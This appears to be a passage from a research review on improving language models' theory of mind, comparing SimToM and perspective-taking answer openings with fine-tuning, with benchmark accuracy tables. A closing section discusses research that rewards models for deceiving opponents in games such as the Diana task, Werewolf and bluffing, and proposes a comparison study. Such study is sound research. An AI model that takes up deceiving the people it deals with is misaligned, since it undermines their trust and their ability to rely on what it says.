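Some researchers have improved scores without any training, by prompting a model to consider the character's point of view first. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SimToM, which uses two prompts. The first gives the model the story and asks which events Sally knows about. The second gives it only those events and asks where Sally will look. Because the second prompt leaves out Anne moving the marble, the model only has to find where Sally left it and no longer has to reason about a false belief.

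GPT-3.5's accuracy on false-belief questions in BigToM rose from 41.0% to 70.5%, and GPT-4's accuracy on those in ToMi rose from 25.5% to 87.8%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step was enough to raise its ToMi accuracy to 74.3%. Combining the two steps in one prompt worked much less well. When people wrote the list of events that the character knew about, the models came close to solving both benchmarks, so most of their difficulty was in deciding who knew what.

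Hiding events from the model could also make it too quick to assume that people are wrong. Half of the BigToM questions in this experiment were true-belief questions, so we can work out the model's accuracy on them from the published averages. We can then calculate *S*, which measures how much the model's answers depend on what the character saw.

| Model | False belief, before → after | True belief, before → after | *S*, before → after |
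|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.5% → 70.5% | 59.8% → 44.0% | 0.07 → 0.15 |
| Llama-2-13B | 41.3% → 61.8% | 61.5% → 54.3% | 0.03 → 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% → 70.5% | 91.8% → 92.8% | 0.33 → 0.63 |
| GPT-4 | 89.0% → 92.0% | 96.0% → 98.0% | 0.85 → 0.90 |

GPT-3.5 improved without getting worse on true beliefs. The smaller Llama model gained 23 points but lost 16 on true beliefs, although these figures are rough because the Llama models often declined to answer.

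Hiding events also prevents a model from recovering anything the first step wrongly removed. *PICTURE* (2026) keeps the whole story in the prompt and has the model state what the character doesn't know.

A simpler method is to write the first words of the model's answer for it. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by starting each answer with the sentence in its title, replacing "Sally" with the character the question was about. Unlike SimToM, this doesn't require a story in which something changes unseen, so it can also be used for questions about emotions and desires. On first-order ToMATO questions, Llama-3-8B improved from 54.9% to 67.5%. It reached 64.0% when its answers started with "Let's think step-by-step" instead, so about three quarters of the gain came from reasoning before answering. The much larger Llama-3-70B improved by only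 two points.

On second-order questions, the smaller model's accuracy rose by about 18 points for both true and false beliefs, so it had not just become more likely to say that people are mistaken. The researchers also tried the opening without a name, "Let's put ourselves in others' shoes", and accuracy on a sample of ToMATO questions fell from 62.8% to 29.4%. A slight rewording reduced it to 16.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers, so this is a poor test of whether naming the character helps it take that character's perspective.

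Prompting raises a model's score on a benchmark much less than training on that benchmark does. When Zhong and colleagues tried SimToM on their 7B model, its OpenToM score rose by three points, compared with 43 from reinforcement learning. But training on OpenToM raised the score on ToMATO, a different benchmark, by only three points. A prompt can't overfit to training stories, so on an unfamiliar test it may help as much as training does.

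### Compared with rewarding deception

No experiment has trained one copy of a model to deceive and another to answer questions about beliefs, then given both the same unfamiliar tests. The closest comparison is the Diana task, where both models played a deceiver and neither the belief reward nor the fooling reward was consistently better.

Non-deceptive training is ahead on standard benchmarks, mainly because nobody has tested deception-trained models on them. Zhong and colleagues found modest gains on two benchmarks that their model had not been trained on. Xiao and colleagues did not test their deception-trained models on any standard benchmarks, and neither did the researchers who trained models on hidden-role games.

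Deception training may have an advantage in conversation. Models trained on benchmark stories are told who was in the room, so they get no practice in finding out what someone knows, whereas the defender in the Diana task has to ask or infer it. In Decrypto, the Llama model trained on ExploreToM's stories was no better at intercepting codes, which fits this concern, although the test covered only ten games. But role guessing in Werewolf and the listening penalty in Among Us also made models interpret what people said and did, and neither rewarded lying.

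Neither kind of training has been shown to produce a general improvement. Models trained on Hi-ToM learned regularities in its program-generated stories, and models trained to bluff against Gemma lost their advantage against a new opponent. Almost all of these models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones might generalise better. Even so, a gain of 40 or 60 points on the practised task predicted very little about performance on other tasks, so a large gain in a deceptive game would also be weak evidence of better theory of mind.

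The missing comparison would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could test the trained Diana defenders on OpenToM and ToMATO, and test a model trained on OpenToM in the defender's role. If practice at lying teaches something that practice at answering questions doesn't, the defenders should keep more of their advantage than the OpenToM-trained model does when the two swap tests.
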